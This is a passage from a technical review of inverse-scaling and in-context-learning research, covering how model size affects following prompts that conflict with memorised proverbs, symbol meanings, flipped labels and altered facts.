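Ten of the eleven winning tasks use multiple-choice scoring. The experimenter takes the probability the model gives each listed answer after the prompt, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and marks the item correct if the right answer has the highest probability. With two options, guessing scores 50%. Crowd workers also answered at least 50 items per task, and on the three tasks discussed below they agreed with the official answer every time. The organisers needed this check because anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the answer key of a true-or-false quiz.

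McKenzie and colleagues grouped the winning tasks by suspected cause and attributed four to a "strong prior", their hypothesis that larger models rely more on pretraining and therefore less on the prompt. Three of these are Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine. The fourth, Prompt Injection, concerns competing instructions and uses a different score.

There is independent evidence that larger models memorise more. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who found that a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. They also cite work showing that models memorise repeated passages far more often than passages that occur once, and proverbs are among the most repeated text. But it doesn't follow that larger models rely less on the prompt. Suppose a small model favours "fonder" over "heavy" by 4 to 1 before it sees the instruction, and a large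 one by 1,000 to 1. If the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 10 in the small model and by 50 in the large one, the small model passes and the large one fails, although the prompt moved the large one further. Scores can therefore fall with size even if larger models rely more on the prompt.

### Copying an error, altering a proverb, redefining a symbol

Each of the 7,344 prompts in Resisting Correction contains an instruction to repeat the input, two examples of sentences copied exactly, and a third sentence with something wrong in it. In one item the third sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model must choose between "prios" and "priors". Other items change a word in a famous quotation or turn a singular into a plural. Small models usually copy the sentence as written, and larger ones correct it more often. Exact copying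 declined more steeply with size in two fine-tuned series than in the base models.

Memo Trap has 936 items like the "Absence makes the heart grow" prompt, with no worked examples. Its result is the most uniform of the three, since the model series behave alike despite their different training text.

Redefine has 1,244 items, including the one that sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit. Its author expected larger models to have more trouble setting aside the usual meanings of symbols and words. The curves are noisy, but in every series the largest model does worse than the smallest. Every series starts above chance, and more than half end at or below it.

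The table shows the trend with size in each family of base models. OPT is Meta's family, and Gopher is an earlier one from DeepMind. The PaLM results come from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

| Family and parameters | Resisting Correction | Memo Trap | Redefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion), GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion), Anthropic (1.6 million to 52 billion) | Falls | Falls steadily | Falls, with noise |
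| Gopher (44 million to 280 billion) | Falls, then partly recovers | Falls steadily | Falls, with noise |
| Chinchilla (400 million to 70 billion) | Falls, then ends above its start | Falls steadily | Falls to chance or below |
| OPT (125 million to 175 billion) | Falls, then partly recovers | Falls below chance, with an upturn at the end | Falls, with noise |
| PaLM (1 to 540 billion) | Falls, then partly recovers | Falls below chance, with an upturn at the end | Falls below chance |

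Chinchilla's recovery on Resisting Correction is the only one in which the largest model does better than the smallest. The largest model has ten times the parameters of the next one down and was trained on nearly seven times as much text, so we can't tell from this result whether the extra parameters or the extra text helped.

OpenAI supplied results for GPT-4 on five of the tasks but no information about its size or training. GPT-4 did well on several of these that earlier models had failed, such as recognising a valid argument. But on Memo Trap, both the base version and an early fine-tuned version scored below chance, and the base version scored below every GPT-3 model. Because GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3 overall, the Memo Trap result is the most striking single piece of evidence that a model that predicts text better can follow the prompt less well.

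### PaLM up to 540 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, whose largest model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest, on the eleven winning tasks. With the original prompts and scoring, accuracy fell and then rose with size on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still got worse on the other four, including Redefine. Wei and colleagues class Resisting Correction and Memo Trap as U-shaped, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that on both tasks the largest model still scores below the smallest.

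The table gives accuracy in percent. "One example" means the prompt also contained another item from the same task, picked at random, with its correct answer.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | One example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
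| Memo Trap | One example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

Both U-shapes depend heavily on the 1-billion model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens of text, while the other three were trained on 780 billion each. Among those three, Resisting Correction improves with every increase in parameters. Memo Trap is nearly flat between 8 and 62 billion (a drop of about 23 items out of 936) and then improves. Only Redefine keeps getting worse. So on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, the main decline occurs between the 1-billion and 8-billion models, and we can't tell from PaLM whether the extra parameters or the extra text caused it.

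A single example in the prompt raises accuracy on Redefine by 25 points in the largest model and by 10 and 4 points in the middle two, but lowers it in the smallest. On Memo Trap the gains are 1, 5, 13 and 18 points, from the smallest model to the largest. This fits the idea that evidence use grows with size, though accuracy is a crude measure of it. Accuracy counts how many items pass even odds, so a small shift in probability can produce a large gain if many items were already close to that threshold.

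Resisting Correction shows clearly why the content of an example matters. The original prompt already has two worked examples, but neither sentence contains a mistake, so "copy exactly" and "write the sentence correctly" predict the same output. The likelihood ratio between the two tasks is therefore about 1, and adding more examples like these would not change the odds. The added example includes a mistake that the answer preserves. With it, the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models gain 18 and 20 points.

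The choice of example can also change which of the two largest models scores higher. When Wei and colleagues replaced the random example with the same fixed one for every question, the 62-billion-parameter model's score on Memo Trap rose from 44.1% to 69.7%, above the 540-billion-parameter model's 65.9%. An earlier version of the paper also reported that scores on Redefine still fell with size when the prompt included one example, but this was due to an error in the first release of the dataset.

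Wei and colleagues then tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the example includes written reasoning and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. Compared with the same fixed example without the reasoning, this raised the 62-billion model's score on Memo Trap from 69.7% to 90.4% and the 540-billion model's from 65.9% to 82.5%. On Redefine, only the largest model improved, by about six points. With this method, the model has to write the answer itself instead of choosing between two options, and the answer must match exactly. The 1-billion model scored only 4.5% on Memo Trap and 0.8% on Resisting Correction this way, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity for step-by-step reasoning.

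McKenzie and colleagues had used more examples, up to 72, with Anthropic's base models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Adding examples raised the scores of Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and of Gopher on Redefine at every size, but larger models still tended to do worse. On Resisting Correction, accuracy in all three families first rose with the number of examples, then dropped at the two highest counts. Arora and colleagues' law can't explain this drop, because under it each example that favours copying can only raise the log-odds of copying. The drop may occur because the models get worse on very long prompts in general, as many of the models that Arora and colleagues tested did.

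### The same tasks during training

Comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show when in training the problem appears. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, studied this with the Pythia suite, for which EleutherAI released snapshots of each model throughout its training. They tested the eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. This gave 64 measurements per task, and they fitted a regression predicting accuracy from model size, training tokens and the interaction between the two.

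The Memo Trap results match the strong-prior hypothesis. Accuracy falls as models get larger (t = −10.1) and as training goes on (t = −11.3), and it falls faster during training in the larger models (t = −9.7 for the interaction). A t-value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to arise by chance. These values overstate the certainty because eight snapshots from one training run are not independent, but all three are far beyond that threshold.

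On Resisting Correction, Pythia models become more accurate with both size and training. The only exception is the 12-billion-parameter model, which is among the best until it gets worse late in training. On Redefine, size, training and their interaction have no significant effect, although the two largest models appear to decline as they train. Michaelov and Bergen describe such late declines as possible cases of "emergent" inverse scaling, which a linear regression would miss, and add that confirming them would require larger models.

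McKenzie and colleagues have similar data for Anthropic's base models, which they tested at 15 points in training. On Memo Trap and Redefine, accuracy rose with training in the smaller models, but rose and then fell in the larger ones. On Resisting Correction, accuracy at most sizes dipped and then jumped sharply at around a billion tokens, and the largest model's accuracy rose and fell again near the end of training. Plausibly, networks learn to copy from the prompt early, from modest amounts of text, and develop strong expectations about spelling, proverbs and definitions much more slowly. Accuracy would then rise while copying improves and fall once those expectations are strong enough to interfere with it. The Memo Trap results fit this explanation, but nobody measured copying and expectation separately in these runs, so it remains a guess.

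PaLM and Pythia also help correct for selection bias, because neither was used to choose the tasks. Entrants chose tasks on which larger GPT-3 models did worse, and the organisers gave first-round entrants their results on the private models before inviting them to revise and resubmit. Tasks selected this way will tend to show weaker declines on other models. On Pythia, only Memo Trap declined clearly. On PaLM, Redefine declined throughout, while the other two recovered in part.

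### What the scores cannot separate

The most serious weakness is that small models may pass these tests for reasons unrelated to following instructions. The right answer to each of the three sample items appears in the prompt: "prios" in the sentence to copy, "heavy" in the instruction, and 4 as the first digit of 462. A model that tends to repeat what it has just read, and has no strong expectation of its own, will often choose correctly. Wei and colleagues explain the U-shape by saying that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor" task (such as completing the famous quotation), that medium ones can do only the distractor, and that large ones can ignore it. If so, small models should perform at chance. That fits the 1-billion-parameter PaLM model's score of 54.6% on Memo Trap, but not its 92.6% on Resisting Correction or its 71.5% on Redefine.

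In Memo Trap, a small model may not know the proverb, just as the small models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested could not name the author of any book. Performance would then decline at the size where models learn the phrase. The strong-prior hypothesis predicts this, so it isn't a reason to reject the result, but it limits what the result means. The obvious control is to remove the instruction, see which proverbs each model completes, and compare sizes only on proverbs that all the models know.

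Besides items like the one about π, Redefine has items in which the model must treat an expression such as "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9. The competing answer is 1, the first digit of the sum, 1,107. Hardly any model will have memorised that sum, so a model can reach 1 only by doing the addition or something close to it. A small model that can't add may therefore do better on these items than a larger one that can. This is still a conflict between habit and instruction, but it seems wrong to call the competing answer memorised when what grows with size is a skill. McKenzie and colleagues report one accuracy for the whole task, but they also released the items, so the two kinds could easily be scored separately.

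Two-option scoring can also mark an item correct when the model would almost never write the right word. If a model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.002, "fonder" 0.001 and other continuations the remaining 0.997, the item counts as correct. Because the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the score can't distinguish a confident answer from a preference between two very unlikely words. Small models probably gain most from this, since they spread their probability more widely. The format is useful for a Bayesian analysis because the ratio of the two probabilities gives the odds directly, but the published accuracies show only whether those odds favour the right word.

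McKenzie and colleagues point out a flaw in Memo Trap. A model asked to end the quotation with "heavy" might continue with "fonder" and still meet the request, as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule this out. The item they print as an example already has the full stops, so it is unclear how many of the 936 items have the flaw. It probably matters more for larger models, which are better able to construct such endings, and would make them look worse than they are.

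### Newer models and close variants

Nobody appears to have published results for these three tasks across different sizes of a model family from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is an appendix to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which reports results on the prize tasks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. The experiments varied how long the models reasoned, not how large they were. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when extended reasoning was switched on and then held steady as the reasoning grew longer. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the other two barely changed.

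Gema and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning doesn't trigger the same failures as extra training. Their results can't show whether the size trend persists in recent models. A good score from a recent model wouldn't settle this by itself either, because McKenzie and colleagues put the items and their answers online, and later training data may well include them.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tests the same kind of conflict as Redefine in computer code. A short Python program begins by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which returns the length of something, and "print", which displays a value. Correct code must then use each name for the other's job. The test items come from real programs on GitHub, and the model chooses between the original code, which is now wrong, and a corrected version. Larger models choose the original more often.

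*Code over Words* (2026) compares two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a game whose rules give familiar words unfamiliar effects. With the rules in English, the larger model kept to the usual meanings more than the smaller one did, scoring −0.18, where a negative value indicates a bias towards those meanings. With the same rules written as variable assignments in code, its score rose to +0.29, and it did better than the smaller model. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Llama 3 dates from 2024, but the comparison changes only the form of the rules and not their content. *Code over Words* attributes the reversal to code removing words' associations, which would mean a weaker prior. A stronger effect of the evidence could also raise the score, because an assignment in code states unambiguously what a name now means. Code doesn't always help, as the swapped Python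 functions show, because "len" and "print" have strong associations that come from code itself.

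## Do larger models follow flipped labels that smaller models ignore?

On the altered proverbs, larger models keep more closely to the familiar answer. The evidence for the opposite trend comes from experiments that change the labels on worked examples. The first of these made the labels look almost irrelevant. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 16 correctly labelled examples, then with the same examples labelled at random. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and the tests used as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 5 points or less in nearly every case, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

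Other changes to the exemplars lowered scores more. In most set-ups, replacing the input texts with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label set with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars mainly show what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to lay out an answer. If so, the link between an input and its label would come from pretraining.

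### What random labels can show

A model that weighs every label could produce the same result. Suppose the two candidate tasks are "label the sentiment" and "label the sentiment and swap the words". A correct label is evidence for ordinary labelling, and a flipped label is equally strong evidence for the swap. Random labels are correct about half the time, so their contributions to the log-odds nearly cancel and the model stays close to its prior, however far each exemplar moves it. Among 16 random labels, the numbers of correct and flipped labels typically differ by about four, whereas the earlier worked case needed twelve exemplars to overturn a prior of 0.01.

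A prompt with every label wrong is a better test because evidence accumulates across the exemplars. Min and colleagues tested two models this way. MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with extra training on prompts full of exemplars, kept 92% of the benefit of exemplars in classification. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no exemplars. In multiple choice, wrong answers hardly affected either model, but this is weak evidence about flipping because, when a question has several wrong options, a run of wrong answers doesn't demonstrate any one alternative rule.

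The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On sentences from financial news, random labels alone cost GPT-J nearly 14 points.

### Flipping every label

Lu and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. Their seven tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of financial news, whether a sentence is subjective, what kind of answer a question asks for, whether two questions are duplicates, whether one sentence entails another, and whether a comment is hate speech. Prompts had 16 exemplars per class, and each task had 100 test items. They left the question-type task, which has six classes, out of the flipping experiment. They also left out entailment for PaLM, because those prompts were too long for it.

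The experiment covered five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT (OpenAI's instruction-tuned models), Codex (OpenAI's models for code), PaLM, and Flan-PaLM (instruction-tuned PaLM).

The test items keep their true labels, and guessing scores 50% on a two-way task. A model that ignores the exemplars' labels still scores well above 50% when all of them are flipped, while a model confused by the contradiction scores closer to 50%. To score far below 50%, a model has to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones and consistently give the opposite label, which it could only have learned from the exemplars. A model that scores 80% with ordinary labels would score 20% if it fully followed the flipped ones.

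The average accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had followed the flipped labels completely, so the drop was about 84% of the possible change. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat, often above 50%. GPT-3 models fell to about 50% but not significantly below it, even at 175 billion parameters.

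An average below 50% doesn't always mean that a model followed the flipped labels, because models (especially small ones) occasionally answer with something that isn't one of the labels, which also lowers accuracy. That can't explain an average of 22.5% in a model that scores 90.3% with ordinary labels. Averages near 50% are harder to interpret. GPT-3's largest model, davinci, did no better than guessing on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct labels, so it had no classification to reverse, and its scores on those tasks don't show how strong its prior is.

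On the subjectivity task, accuracy fell for models of every family and size when the labels were flipped, and Lu and colleagues say the reason is unclear. Under the Bayesian account, one possible reason is that the models would have a weaker prior to overcome, because "subjective" and "objective" appear beside sentences much less often in ordinary text than "positive" and "negative" appear beside reviews. This is a guess, since nobody measured the prior for each task, but it would be easy to check by asking each model for labels with no exemplars in the prompt.

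### Labels without meanings

Lu and colleagues also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". The two possible mappings then start out about equally likely, because pretraining gives no reason to call a good review "foo" rather than "bar". Accuracy therefore depends on how well the model uses the evidence in the prompt and whether it can tell the classes apart.

Small models lost much more accuracy from this change than large ones. Extra exemplars also helped the larger models more in the three families tested (GPT-3 without davinci, Codex and PaLM). On entailment with eight exemplars per class, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the 540-billion model scored well above it. Film reviews were easier, and even small models scored above chance on them after a few exemplars.

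These results are better evidence than the flipped labels that larger models make more use of the prompt, since a weaker prior in those models can't explain them. But use of the prompt doesn't always grow with size. In another experiment, each exemplar was a list of whole numbers, labelled by whether a weighted sum of the numbers, with hidden weights, exceeded a threshold. On lists of 16 numbers, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. But the three PaLM models did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, although the largest has almost 70 times as many parameters as the smallest.

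Comparing the two kinds of label gives a rough idea of how much the prior hinders a model. With foo and bar, the InstructGPT model text-curie-001 labelled 94% of film reviews correctly. With flipped labels, it followed the exemplars on only about a fifth of the reviews, a drop of 74 points. It could learn a new mapping but usually failed to apply one that contradicted the normal meanings of the words. Medium-sized models had the largest gaps. Small models often couldn't learn foo and bar either, and the largest did fairly well with both kinds of label.

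On the Bayesian account, the middle-sized models already make good use of evidence, but not enough to overcome a strong prior with 32 exemplars. The InstructGPT models are not ideal for this comparison, though, because instruction tuning can itself strengthen a model's preference for ordinary labels.

### How much of this is size?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. Yet they class every GPT-3 model as "small", including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, because davinci behaves like the small ones. If a model counts as small because it fails to flip, then "small models fail to flip" is true by definition. By parameter count, davinci is a very large model that did not override its prior, so parameter count alone can't be sufficient for that ability.

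The most dramatic result came from text-davinci-002, which shows that some capable models can follow flipped labels. But we can't place that model on an axis of parameters, data or compute, because OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. Lu and colleagues assumed that the models' names reflect increasing scale of some kind. Model families also differ in their training text and tuning.

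PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its models differ only in size. The trend holds there too, but it is weaker than for InstructGPT. The comparison covers three models with 100 items per task, so accuracy on a single task has a margin of about ten points either way. These data are enough to establish the large falls in accuracy but not to locate a threshold.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the test on Meta's Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used five binary classification tasks, with 16 exemplars and 1,000 test prompts per task, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell more in the larger models, while in the smaller ones it stayed flat and seldom dropped below chance. The pattern appeared in both base and chat models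 and was, on average, similar or stronger in the base models.

This is useful support because the model sizes are public and the test sets are ten times larger. It does not isolate the effect of parameter count, since the models span more than one generation of Llama. It also makes size a less likely explanation for GPT-3's result, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did what davinci could not with 175 billion.

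Shi and colleagues describe flipped labels as noise and larger models as less robust to it, in line with their theory that larger networks pick up more features of the input, including irrelevant ones. That description suits a prompt with half its labels flipped. When all the labels are flipped, the prompt contains no noise because every exemplar fits the same rule, so a low score against the true labels means the model has learned that rule.

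They also inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts and measured attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the relevant text, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the relevant and the irrelevant text. This is evidence that the larger model is easier to distract, which is a separate question from whether it can adopt a consistent label swap.

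### An override rate that has to be zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. He tested eight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, with one, two, four or eight examples. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" that was exactly zero across thousands of predictions.

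He defines this rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the inverted label. For an admiring review the true label is POS and the inverted label is NEG, and no answer can be both. In the three-way entailment tasks the inversion moves every label to a different one, so the same problem arises. In symbols, the rate counts answers f(x) for which

$$f(x) = y^*(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = \phi(y^*(x)), \qquad \text{where } \phi(y) \neq y \text{ for every label } y$$

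Every model scores zero on this measure, including one that flips every single label. The zero therefore tells us nothing about the models.

Krishna Kumar also reports the share of answers that match the inverted label. The table gives his results in percent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the five two-way datasets. The last three columns are for prompts with eight exemplars.

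| Dataset | Accuracy, no exemplars | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, inverted labels | Agreement with the inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

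On both sets of film reviews, eight inverted exemplars raised the model's agreement with the inverted labels from about 8 or 10% to just over half. This is a large response from a model that supposedly can't override its prior. Krishna Kumar interprets the even split as incoherence, because the model follows neither the ordinary meanings nor the inverted ones consistently, but a model close to its crossing point would also split evenly. He stopped at eight exemplars, where accuracy on film reviews was still falling steeply, so the obvious next step is to try 16 or 32.

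The prompts also open with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG. That instruction is evidence for the labels' ordinary meanings, so the exemplars have to outweigh both it and the prior. The case that label meanings are rigid is stronger on the tasks with more than two classes. The same model agreed with the inverted labels on only 24 to 27% of entailment questions, which have three options, and on 21% of news topics, which have four.

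### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Surprisingly, accuracy in the row for duplicate questions rose from 40.6% with no exemplars to 71.6% with exemplars whose labels were all wrong. The wrong labels cannot have taught the model the right ones, so the exemplars must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing the kind of question and what an answer looks like.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the available labels, then answers from what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not supply. To separate the two, they compared prompts with correct labels, prompts with random labels (which can only help recognition) and prompts with arbitrary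 symbols for labels (which require learning). They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OPT models from 350 million to 66 billion and LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion on 16 classification datasets.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or with the number of exemplars. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight exemplars. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both, and in the largest models with 32 exemplars it was well above accuracy with random labels. This rise was less steep for entailment than for sentiment.

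This explains why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels. Their set-up relied mostly on recognition, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that davinci, given 16 exemplars, did as well with numbers for labels as with ordinary labels. But in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the same model had the biggest losses of its family on many tasks when foo and bar replaced the ordinary labels. The two teams used different prompts and datasets, and a model can more easily match its score with ordinary labels when that score is low, but neither point fully explains the conflict.

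On the Bayesian account, task recognition and task learning may be the same process starting from different prior odds. Recognising sentiment labelling takes very little evidence because the task already has a high prior. Adopting an arbitrary or inverted mapping takes more, so differences in how small and large models use evidence can show more clearly. Pan and colleagues allow that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the exemplars to some concept from pretraining.

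An appendix to *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) tests exemplars of the form "a(?)b=", where the answer is always one more than the sum of the two numbers. With a few exemplars the model retrieves ordinary addition, and with more it learns to add the extra one. The demonstration uses only a few prompts, with zero, two or eight exemplars, but the results follow the order the odds formula predicts, since addition has a much higher prior and only a longer prompt can overcome it.

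Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models adaptively to outperform a larger one with more than twice the parameters. Some of the advantage of size may therefore come from having both abilities at once.

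### Do small models really ignore flipped labels?

Accuracy changes only when a model's preferred answer changes, so a flat score doesn't show that the model ignored the exemplars. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore also recorded the probabilities that models gave to the answers. It tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of exemplars from zero to the most that fit in the context window.

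With random labels on film reviews, only the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model lost much accuracy. But the log-likelihood of the right labels also fell for the 7-billion-parameter model, by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the larger one. The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Random labels barely hurt the small models on the entailment tasks, where they did little better than guessing anyway.

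A Bayesian learner can respond this way to random labels if it also considers a third possibility, that the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Every contradictory pair of exemplars adds evidence for that possibility, and a model that makes more use of evidence would adopt it sooner and become less certain of its answers. This fits the larger models' stronger reaction to random labels and the increase in uncertainty that Kossen and colleagues saw as the context grew.

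With fully flipped labels, the models they tested followed the exemplars more often than chance, so they dispute the claim that small models do not change their predictions. They agree that the prior still has an effect, because predictions with flipped labels stayed less certain than with ordinary ones and levelled off as the prompt filled up. In LLaMA-2, this gap in uncertainty shrank with size on film reviews, from 0.52 at 7 billion parameters to 0.17 at 70 billion, but grew on news topics, from 0.75 to 1.00.

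Kossen and colleagues read the plateau as a permanent effect of pretraining that no number of exemplars can remove. If so, it contradicts the law of Arora and colleagues, under which the prior eventually stops mattering. A low plateau could still fit the law, though, because the law's curve levels off at P₊, the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own answers. A model may have settled on "swap the labels" but apply that task less reliably than the ordinary one. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of the model's belief about the task, which the label probabilities don't provide.

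They also told the models explicitly that the labels were flipped. This helped when there were few exemplars but made no difference when there were many, as we would expect if the statement shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount that many exemplars outweigh.

The experiments differ a good deal in how much evidence they supplied.

| Study | Exemplars per prompt | Smaller models with fully flipped labels |
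|---|---|---|
| Krishna Kumar | Up to 8 | The 8-billion model follows the flip on about half of film reviews |
| Shi and colleagues | 16 | Accuracy stays flat and seldom falls below chance |
| Lu and colleagues | 32 | Accuracy stays fairly flat and often remains above chance |
| Kossen and colleagues | As many as fit | Better than guessing at following the flip |

Prompt length probably explains part of the disagreement about small models, because a model that makes modest use of evidence needs a long enough prompt for that evidence to outweigh its prior. But it can't explain all of it, since eight exemplars had a large effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, while 16 or 32 hardly affected earlier models of about the same size. Later small models seem either to use exemplars better than earlier ones or to start from a weaker prior.

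### Recent small models

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers a wider range of architectures, including state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary instead of attending back to each token. One test replaced labels such as "hate" with "non-hate" to see whether models would follow the flipped labels. Every model learned to do so on the tasks tested, including models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, which is surprising if the ability emerges only in large models. The attention-based models improved the most with additional examples.

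Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the natural log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, which is the log-odds used in the Bayesian account. On prompts with labels like foo and bar, exchanging the two labels throughout moved the log-odds by 7.18 in Qwen3-4B, 5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and 4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. If the two arrangements are equally easy, half of each figure is the model's log-odds for the correct label, which gives odds of about 36, 16 and 12 to 1. The tasks were easy, such as telling English from Spanish, but models of this size can evidently learn arbitrary labels with some confidence.

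Parameter counts understate how much compute went into training such models. Based on the reported numbers of training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used roughly three times as much compute as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. It could therefore be true both that small models can now follow flipped labels and that doing so takes a lot of training compute.

Gao and Gao traced the answers to attention heads, the units that copy information from earlier tokens. Some heads store the class of each exemplar's sentence alongside its label, and others compare the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching label. When the labels are meaningful words, the same kinds of head carry the part of the log-odds that follows the exemplars, while the part that follows the words' meanings lies outside this circuit. This gives some support to treating evidence and prior as separate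 quantities, since they appear to take at least partly different routes through the network.

In one model family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the log-odds for flipped labels rose with size, as did the influence of a group of attention heads that suppress the effect of word meaning. So the size trend also appears at scales where Lu and colleagues found little flipping.

The same work offers a possible reason why each additional exemplar adds less evidence. Each head that reads the exemplars gives a roughly fixed total of attention to those that match the new sentence, so additional matching exemplars have to share it. However, the formula that Gao and Gao fitted to these heads failed on longer prompts, and the prompts in the study had at most twelve exemplars. The flipped-label tests so far on models from 2025 and 2026 also seem to stop at about 12 billion parameters, leaving the largest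 current models untested.

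## When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, which do larger models believe?

Few of the flipped-label experiments measured how strongly each model favoured the ordinary labels before it saw the exemplars. This prior is easy to measure when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact. The usual prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and the experimenter counts how often the model answers "Warsaw" and "London". Asking the question without the false sentence measures the prior, and the change in the answers when the sentence is added measures the effect of the evidence.

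Most of these studies count answers and don't record probabilities, so their results show how often the evidence outweighs the prior, but not by how much.

### The first experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions that came with a passage containing the answer. They replaced every mention of the answer with another name, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Their main models were versions of Google's T5, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

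$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. On the fine-tuning questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in the 60-million-parameter model to at least 50% in the 11-billion-parameter model.

Much of that memory came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the fine-tuning questions but 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared in fine-tuning. The filter also doesn't establish that a model knew the answer, since the model could have read it in the unaltered passage. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the ratio can't distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that never knew the original answer.

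How much a model relies on a passage depends on its training as well as its size. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models on passages from a poorer search system, the models ignored altered passages more often. When they added altered passages to the training set, the memorisation ratio on the fine-tuning questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model that reads many passages at once. In Bayesian terms, a passage is stronger evidence for a model whose training passages were reliable.

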